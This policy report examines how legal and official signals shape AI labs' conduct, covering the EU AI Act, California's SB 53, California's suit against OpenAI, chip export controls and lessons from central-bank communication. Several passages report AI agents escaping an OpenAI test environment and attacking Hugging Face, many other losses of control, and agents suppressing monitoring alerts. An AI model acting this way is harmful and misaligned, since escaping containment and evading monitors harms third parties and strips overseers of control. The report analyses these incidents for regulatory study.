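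The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models itself and require a developer to correct problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's preferred first tool and writes that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The office had already been holding these talks for a year, and developers had been sending it information about how they assess risks. A developer that knows its next model will rank among the most advanced must also tell the Commission. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office may intensify the talks after August and use its formal powers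 if they fail. The law firm adds that European data protection and human rights bodies have called for stronger enforcement.

This approach suits a regulator that knows less than the companies it supervises, but it weakens the signal to everyone else. A private dialogue might persuade one lab to repair its safeguards, but other labs would never hear of it. Lawfare argues that the office's actions in its first months will decide whether developers treat the code as serious or merely symbolic. If the office works mainly through private talks, outsiders will struggle to judge its work, and a lab that never sees a fine may conclude that the risk of one is small.

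The office faced an early test of its new powers. Soares (2026) points out that these powers took effect just days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, which happened in the United States and fell to California to handle.

### California's SB 53

On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

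These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and review it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a report on the model's capabilities and the results of their risk assessments. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings.

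Most of the large labs had already published safety frameworks, often after promising to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic published its own in 2023, and in December 2025 it published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. The law therefore mainly affected existing documents. A lab that dropped or ignored its framework had previously risked some bad publicity, and now it could face a penalty.

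Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check whether they keep them. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Because companies write the commitments themselves, they also have a reason to keep them vague.

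In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" and argued that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Whether OpenAI had broken the law therefore depended on the interpretation of a sentence in its own framework.

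Legislators had also weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

SB 53's limit on which incidents developers must report mattered within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on experimental models when about 700 AI agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody died. KQED explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the state concluded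 that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The law also did not cover similar incidents later reported at Anthropic and Meta.

Newsom's office replied that the law "was designed to be updated" as threats change. By the end of September he had signed new laws that his office described as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had wanted outside auditors from the start. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

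In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) judge SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that can inform better laws later. By that standard, missing an incident is worse than imposing a small fine, and they urge California to make sure it learns about serious incidents.

### The suit against OpenAI

California responded to the Hugging Face attack with older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business.

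The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told The Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these claims.

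Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total can be large because courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on some 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

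The table applies the deterrence condition to a hypothetical lab that has annual revenue of $20 billion and would gain $10 million by skipping a safety step.

| Law | Highest penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million | Even certain punishment would only match the gain |
| SB 53, as passed | $1 million per violation | Too small unless there are more than ten violations |
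| California unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | 0.5, if a court counts 8,000 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover, here $600 million | 0.017 |

The EU's figure is a maximum, and the Commission is unlikely to impose it for a first offence. But even a fine a tenth that size would deter the lab if the probability of being fined were 0.17. A court order that delayed training or testing could also cost OpenAI more than any of the Californian penalties.

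The suit gives other labs a reason not to promise more control over their models than they have, but also a reason to give no assurances at all. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other labs may respond by publishing less about their failures. SB 53 could prevent this by requiring disclosure, but only if the state widens the definition of an incident.

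### Federal action against state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. When a similar ban was proposed that autumn as part of the annual defence bill, 36 attorneys general signed a letter against it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left it out.

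On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found most burdensome and to use some federal broadband money as leverage. Wiener called the order "outrageous" but suggested that SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

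A president can't repeal a state law, so the order was a threat to sue. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has carried out that threat at least once, by joining xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Because that law isn't about safety, the case is weak evidence of whether the department would challenge a safety law like SB 53.

The threat could still weaken SB 53 by making labs doubt that the law will last. Suppose complying costs a lab $3 million a year and, while the law stands, saves it $4 million a year in expected penalties and lawsuits. If the lab thinks the law has a 90% chance of surviving, the expected saving is $3.6 million, so it complies. At 70%, the expected saving falls to $2.8 million, and the lab would rather wait.

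However, the labs must do much of the same work for other governments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws and the international rules share a core requirement that developers publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. If a lab needs most of the documents for the EU and New York anyway, SB 53 might add only $0.5 million to its costs. The lab would then comply unless it thought the law had less than a one-in-eight chance of surviving.

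This may be why the federal campaign has had little visible effect on frontier labs. Two months after Trump's order, OpenAI responded to the Midas Project by insisting that it had obeyed SB 53, and did not question the law's validity. The campaign did not deter the states either. New York's governor signed the state's law within two weeks of the order, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot when Bonta filed.

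### Which signals changed what labs did

| Signal | Change in conduct | When it came | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | Two models switched off worldwide | The same day | None |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Most relevant developers signed the code and sent the AI Office information | Before the EU could fine anyone | Several labs already did much of this |
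| SB 53 | Labs' safety frameworks became enforceable | From January 2026 | Labs had published most frameworks voluntarily |
| California's investigation | OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control | Within seven weeks of the September subpoena | Journalists and outside investigators were also asking |

The sudden order had by far the clearest effect, but only on the company that received it and only for eighteen days. Lasting changes in how other labs test or release their models are harder to find. Anthropic promised to cooperate with the government on future releases, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does anything it would not have done otherwise.

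The lawsuit came too late to explain OpenAI's main safety improvements. OpenAI reported on 26 August, before Bonta had announced an investigation, that it was isolating its test environments more strictly, tightening its agents' access to the internet and adding monitoring. Embarrassment over the attack is enough to explain these changes. The investigation was more effective at getting information. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but when state investigators made a legally enforceable demand for records, it admitted to about three times as many, a figure that a year of SB 53 reporting had not produced.

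A legal duty with a fixed start date changed the conduct of more labs than any other signal, and did so before any punishment was possible, though it changed each lab less. The labs knew the date, knew what they had to produce and expected their competitors to face the same demand. The EU's experience with high-risk systems suggests that a date works only while companies believe it will hold. The Hugging Face attack showed that a lab does what the duty covers and can lawfully keep quiet about the rest. If SB 53 had required developers to report any loss of control during testing, California would have known about OpenAI's earlier incidents before the agents reached Hugging Face.

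## Several agencies speaking at once

A lab regulated by the EU, California and the US federal government expects different demands from each. Officials within a single government can also contradict one another, and the lab then has to work out which of them, if any, is describing what that government will do.

Suppose a lab thinks the government would discover half of all violations and act on 40% of those it discovers. The lab then estimates p, the probability of a penalty, at 0.2, below the 0.25 needed to deter it. An agency whose announcements turn out right 80% of the time now announces that the government will act. It is four times as likely to announce this when it is true as when it is false, so the odds of action rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of 0.73. The lab's p rises to 0.36 and it complies. Then another agency with the same record announces that the government will not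 act. The odds fall back to 2:3 and p to 0.2, so the lab is no longer deterred.

| What the lab hears | Estimated chance that the government will act |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| One agency announces action | 0.73 |
| Two equally reliable agencies both announce action | 0.91 |
| Two equally reliable agencies contradict each other | 0.40 |
| The deciding agency announces action, another denies it | 0.89 |
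| The deciding agency denies action, another announces it | 0.05 |

The last two rows assume that the deciding agency's announcements turn out right 95% of the time and the other agency's 60%. A contradiction between them then does little harm, because the lab knows which agency to believe. If the lab can't tell which agency decides, the same two announcements leave the lab at 0.40 again. A government can therefore tolerate considerable open disagreement among its agencies if outsiders know which one decides.

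The table also assumes that the agencies reach their views separately. If one agency only repeats the other, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single announcement, and the lab should stay at 0.73.

### Many voices at central banks

Central banks are a good test of these calculations because their officials speak often and decide on fixed dates. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has up to 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time, and most members give speeches between meetings.

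Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2013), in *Dispersed communication by central bank committees and the predictability of monetary policy*, studied 80 Fed meetings between February 1994 and May 2004. They collected 172 statements that committee members made between meetings and sorted them by whether the speaker leaned towards higher rates, lower rates or neither. They then scored the disagreement before each meeting from 0 (every speaker leaned the same way) to 1 (the speakers were as divided as possible). They measured the surprise in each decision as the gap between the decision and the average forecast in a Reuters poll of analysts taken a few days earlier.

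The average surprise was about 3.4 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Full disagreement added about five basis points, but the average disagreement score was 0.25, so disagreement added a little over one basis point to a typical surprise. Ehrmann and Fratzscher estimate that disagreement accounted for between a third and a half of analysts' errors. At a given level of disagreement, each extra speech made the decision about one basis point easier to predict.

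Officials may disagree because the economy is hard to assess, which would make decisions hard to predict even if nobody gave speeches. Ehrmann and Fratzscher tried to separate the effect of disagreement from that of economic uncertainty by controlling for how far private forecasters disagreed about growth and inflation, and for how much interest rates had been moving. The effect of disagreement remained, although they warn that 80 meetings is a small sample.

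Lustenberger and Rossi (2020), in *Does Central Bank Transparency and Communication Affect Financial and Macroeconomic Forecasts?*, counted central bankers' speeches in 73 countries and compared the counts with private forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. The number of speeches rose from about 150 in 1998 to nearly 900 in 2014. More speeches went with larger forecast errors and more disagreement among forecasters. Publishing committee members' votes also made interest-rate forecasts worse. Lustenberger and Rossi suspect that independent central banks have larger committees and so more conflicting voices, but they call this result preliminary.

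The two studies appear to disagree about whether frequent speeches help, but their results are compatible if committees that talk more also contradict themselves more. Lustenberger and Rossi counted speeches without recording whether they contradicted one another. The safer lesson for an agency enforcing AI rules is that contradiction does harm, because the evidence that frequent talk does harm by itself is weaker.

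How much harm officials do by contradicting each other depends on how they make decisions. *Communication by Central Bank Committee Members* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2007) compared the Fed, whose members spoke individually but decided collectively, with the European Central Bank, whose members did both collectively. Investors predicted the two banks' decisions equally well. A Fed official who disagrees in a speech still has to settle the question with colleagues at the next meeting, but American agencies with powers over AI often have no such meeting.

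A listener can also give more weight to speakers close to the decision. Jansen and de Haan (2005), in *Is a word to the wise indeed enough?*, found that in the euro's first years, comments by the ECB's Executive Board and by senior officials of Germany's Bundesbank revealed more about future interest rates than comments by the heads of national central banks. But a simple formula based on economic data predicted the ECB's decisions better than the comments did. A chip seller has no such formula for predicting Washington's decisions, so it must rely more on what officials say.

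### Why officials compete to be heard

Officials sometimes contradict each other because they hope to influence the decision. *Central Banking with Many Voices* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) models two Fed officials, one who wants a low interest rate and one who wants a high one. Between meetings, each can leak selected facts to change what investors expect. This works because the committee looks indecisive if it sets a different rate from the one it has led investors to expect.

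Suppose the officials want 2% and 4%, so that without leaks they would settle on 3%. If only the official who wants 4% leaks, investors expect 4%. A committee that weighs its own compromise and investors' expectations equally then sets 3.5%. The other official therefore leaks too. The two distortions cancel out, investors expect 3%, and neither official gains anything.

Both officials have lost some freedom to respond to news, though. If news before the meeting makes 3.5% the right compromise, the committee moves only to 3.25%, because it has led investors to expect 3%. They would both have been better off if neither had leaked, but each does better by leaking, whether or not the other does. This prisoner's dilemma arises only if their disagreement is large relative to the amount of news likely to arrive before the meeting. When they disagree less, both can keep quiet.

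Rules against leaking have not stopped leaks. Vissing-Jorgensen found 114 Fed documents from 1948 to 2013 that discussed leaks, but knew of only one policymaker who had resigned over a leak. That was Jeffrey Lacker, the head of the Richmond Fed, who left in 2017 over a 2012 leak to a research firm.

Officials who work on AI have similar reasons to leak. Whoever revealed in June 2026 that a panel had approved DeepSeek's listing may have hoped to make it harder for the White House to keep blocking the listing. Such a leak can shift the decision if the other side does not respond.

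Many central banks also forbid public comment just before a decision. The ECB has a seven-day quiet period because markets are very sensitive then to anything its officials say. Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2009), in *Purdah*, found that American short-term interest rates reacted three to four times as strongly to comments in the quiet days before a Fed meeting as to those at other times.

Central bankers also break this rule. In *The (Not So) Quiet Period*, Rieder and Gnan used confidential data on the ECB from 2008 to 2021 and found that breaches happened regularly and moved markets up to twice as much as a typical speech. They found no sign that members without a vote at the coming meeting used breaches to limit their colleagues' choices, which suggests that the competition Vissing-Jorgensen describes does not explain every breach.

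### A smuggling case on the day of the H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, a $160 million chip-smuggling case. Two businessmen were in custody, a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and the government had seized more than $50 million of chips. The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) described a network that "threatens our Nation's security". According to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*, the smugglers had relabelled the chips "SANDKYAN" to get them past export controls.

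That same day, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Later that week, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked on the Senate floor whether he would "muzzle his own Justice Department", according to Sri's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*.

The two announcements were legally compatible, because a government can license chip sales and still prosecute smuggling. Lawyers advising exporters treated the prosecution as the announcement to act on. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) called it an escalation and told companies that the government treated wilful violations as serious national security crimes that could bring long prison sentences.

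The announcements conflicted over why the law mattered. If the chips endangered the country, it was odd to sell them for a 25% share, and a defendant could make that point to a jury or a sentencing judge. BIS itself also sent conflicting signals. The Department of Justice's *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025) lists the head of BIS's Dallas enforcement office as a speaker, and five weeks later BIS published the rule that eased H200 sales.

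The permission could even have helped the prosecutors by making smuggling less profitable. If a legal route cut a smuggler's gain from 10 to 4 and the penalty stayed at 40, the probability of punishment needed to deter the smuggler would fall from 0.25 to 0.1. But Beijing then kept most H200s out, so Chinese buyers who could not get them legally still had a reason to pay smugglers.

### The dispute over Chinese firms' subsidiaries

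In May 2026 officials disagreed about what the rules had been for the past year. The confusion arose because, for some chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement covering Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries to another part of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, compliance staff at chip distributors began to ask whether BIS had also suspended the older requirement.

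Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that subsidiaries of Chinese technology companies in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere then obtained advanced chips, sometimes assuming they needed no licence. On 29 May an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS published guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for such sales.

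The word "continue" mattered because BIS maintained that it had enforced the requirement without a break since 2023. Within days, Bloomberg reported that officials had spent the week arguing over whether their own policy had opened a gap, and whether companies had used that gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without approval.

The guidance settled the matter for future sales, but the dispute weakened the threat of prosecution for past ones. According to BIS, a distributor that sold to a Chinese subsidiary in 2025 had broken the law. But to convict an exporter, prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful, and a distributor could now point out that some government officials had thought the sale might be legal.

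Suppose a distributor read the guidance and estimated a 0.3 chance of a penalty for such a sale. If the reported dispute halved that estimate to 0.15, the distributor would have less reason to report the sale voluntarily and more reason to wait. It could also infer that BIS had not been checking such sales closely. Evidence that BIS had stopped even one such sale in the previous year would have done much to settle the dispute.

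### A rule that another department wrote

Agencies normally present rules as their own work, but BIS attributed the November 2026 rule on remote access to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

BIS gave no explanation, but the timing suggests possible motives. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the administration's first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. That month, Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Lutnick for the delay in listing Megaspeed. The Treasury may have wanted the credit, or Commerce may have wanted the industry to know whom to blame.

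A data centre operator could conclude from the National Security Council's involvement that the White House was less likely to drop the rule within weeks, as it had done with the affiliates rule. But the operator could also expect weaker enforcement, because BIS decides on the licences case by case and may not strictly apply a rule it distances itself from. Suppose the attribution raised the chance that the rule would last from 0.6 to 0.9 but lowered the chance that BIS would refuse a typical licence from 0.7 to 0.5. The chance that the operator would lose its Chinese customer would then rise only from 0.42 to 0.45.

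Supporters of the rule in Congress ignored the question of authorship. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the rule "sends a message to the CCP that America is serious". BIS's first licence decisions will give operators better evidence than such statements.

### Divided officials and Chinese open-weight models

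Officials have also disagreed about whether American companies should be free to use Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, describes four earlier attempts to restrict these models, citing unnamed sources.

| Body | Attempt in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Put several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List |
| National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Publish an advisory on threats from Chinese labs |
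| White House | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Commerce Department | Use its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models |

Officials who wanted to protect innovation from regulation blocked all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3, and officials who put national security first had gained influence. David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, publicly argued that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

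An American startup that used a Chinese model therefore had little reason to believe an official's threat of a ban, since all four earlier attempts had failed, which suggested that a fifth would probably fail too. But some of the people responsible for that record had since left, so the change of staff was itself an enforcement signal, and probably a stronger one than any threat that month. A startup that followed only official announcements could have missed it.

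One of Axios' sources expected a "slower and more durable" mix of procurement rules, threats of listing and pressure on American users, rather than an outright ban. Officials who can't agree on a ban can each still take one of these steps with their own powers. Together, the steps may discourage companies from using Chinese models without any decision that a company could challenge or a newspaper could report as policy.

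### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The contradictions reached the courts in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert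 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were treating Anthropic's models as assets to protect. In June the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign access to two of them. In September the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, signed the advisory on Chinese companies' copying of American models. Two months earlier, the administration had accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model.

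These positions can both be true, since a model can be worth stealing even if the military distrusts its supplier. But other American labs would want to know whether they will be penalised for limiting military use. The California ruling suggests that the government can't punish a company for arguing in public, while the appeals ruling suggests that it can exclude a supplier whose control over its product worries the military. Refusing the Pentagon's terms could lead to either kind of case, so until the courts settle this, a cautious lab should assume that the government has at least one lawful way to penalise it.

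### When disagreement helps

Outsiders can also learn more when agencies contradict each other than when they share a common line. Vissing-Jorgensen cites a 1986 result by economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that when two rivals compete to inform a decision maker, the truth comes out as long as, in every situation, at least one of them prefers the decision a fully informed person would make. The dispute over DeepSeek's listing worked roughly like this, because outsiders learned information from leaks that no official had announced.

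Vissing-Jorgensen doubts that the result applies to the Fed, because disclosure limits what the committee can do afterwards. This objection is weaker for AI enforcement, because a government that wants to deter labs often gains by limiting its freedom to back down. For example, a leak that embarrasses officials into acting can make the next threat more believable.

Hardliners can also make a threat more believable if they have power of their own. Suppose a lab would gain 10 from copying and lose 40 if penalized. It is sure the government would discover the copying, but puts the chance that the president would then act at 0.2. Its expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so it copies. If Congress might also force sanctions, with an independent chance of 0.3, the chance of a penalty rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44. The expected penalty is now 17.6, so the lab stops.

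This works only if the hardliners punish copying in particular. If they would sanction the lab with probability 0.3 whether or not it copied, stopping cuts the probability of a penalty only from 0.44 to 0.30. That reduction is worth 5.6 to the lab, down from 8 before the hardliners joined in. The proposed bans on government use of Chinese models would weaken the incentive to stop in this way, because they apply whether or not a lab copied.

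Experienced listeners pay attention to who is speaking. *Speaking of Inflation* (Granziera, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,134 speeches by Fed officials from 1995 to 2024 and measured how strongly each speaker cared about inflation. Warnings of rising inflation generally led professional forecasters to expect more of it. But when the warnings came from officials with a reputation for fighting inflation, forecasters lowered their expectations, apparently because they expected those officials to act. Households did not distinguish between speakers in this way. Nvidia's lawyers can probably discount a statement from an official who lacks the power to carry it out, but a small chip reseller in Penang may not be able to.

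An institution that speaks with one voice can also mislead people. The Swiss National Bank's policymakers all take the same public line, yet in January 2015 the bank abandoned its limit on the value of the franc only days after affirming that the limit was necessary (Bosley 2017, *Too Much Central Bank Talk Means 'Confusion Not Clarity'*). Public disagreement among its officials would have made the bank harder to read, but it might have given investors who trusted the bank some warning.

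### Remedies for mixed messages

The five cases have different causes, so no one remedy suits them all.

| Remedy | Where it could have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One designated speaker | Rumours of a ban on Chinese open-weight models | Officials who can't speak openly may leak instead |
| Joint statement | The smuggling case and the H200 decision | Agencies may agree only on vague wording |
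| Published interagency decision | The listings held back in June 2026 | Officials find it harder to change course |
| Written rule instead of an announcement | Chinese firms' subsidiaries | It takes longer, and the president can still suspend it |
| Quiet period | The public quarrel over Megaspeed | It needs a decision with a known date |

Fed watchers tend to favour having one designated speaker. In a 2016 Brookings survey that Vissing-Jorgensen cites, 64% of respondents wanted the heads of the regional Fed banks to speak less and 51% wanted the chair to speak more. The Fed's chair leads the committee that decides, but in AI enforcement a commerce secretary could speak only for BIS, not for prosecutors, the Pentagon or a president who might overrule all of them before a summit. If others can overrule the speaker, the message may be clear but wrong. The arrangement would work best for a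 narrow subject, such as the Entity List, with the chair of the listing committee as the speaker.

Joint statements take little effort and are most useful when two agencies are doing things that look contradictory. On 8 December 2025, Commerce and Justice could have announced together that approved buyers would soon be able to apply for H200s and that anyone who evaded the licensing system would still face prison. They would have had to explain why the chip was safe to sell to some Chinese companies and not others, and the government might not have had an explanation ready. A joint statement is also more credible if each agency has checked the claim for itself. The advisory on distillation that three agencies signed in September 2026 was probably more credible for this reason, because readers could assume that each agency had looked at the evidence.

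Published decisions go further by showing what the agencies decided. The Fed began announcing its rate changes in February 1994, after leaks and pressure from Congress. It made 62 of its 93 rate changes between scheduled meetings from 1982 to 1993, but only 7 of 62 from 1994 to 2016. Publication coincided with a more predictable timetable, but it also made the Fed slower to react between meetings.

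The listing committee could do the same by publishing each decision and its reasons, along with any later White House decision to hold the listing back. It would do better not to publish how each agency voted, both because of Lustenberger and Rossi's result on voting records and because the votes would show Beijing which departments to lobby. It would also have to delay some publications, since a company that learns of an approved listing before it takes effect will stock up.

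With such a timetable, officials could observe a **quiet period**, making no comment on a company's case from the time the committee set a date to consider it until the committee decided. Central bankers regularly breach their own quiet periods, which suggests that this one would reduce officials' comments but not end them, and it would not bind members of Congress.

Written rules are the best way to clear up confusion about what the law requires. If BIS had formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and listed the older requirements that still applied, distributors would not have had to guess about Chinese subsidiaries a year later. It could have done this quickly with an interim final rule. BIS could also state in every press release and post which document has legal force, and that readers should follow that document if the two differ. This would have helped in the Ascend episode,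 when BIS softened its press release but left the guidance unchanged.

Rules do not help when officials disagree about policy, as they did over open-weight models. In that case, the government could honestly say that it has not decided and that a named body will decide by a specific date. Companies could then stop trying to guess the outcome from each official's remarks.
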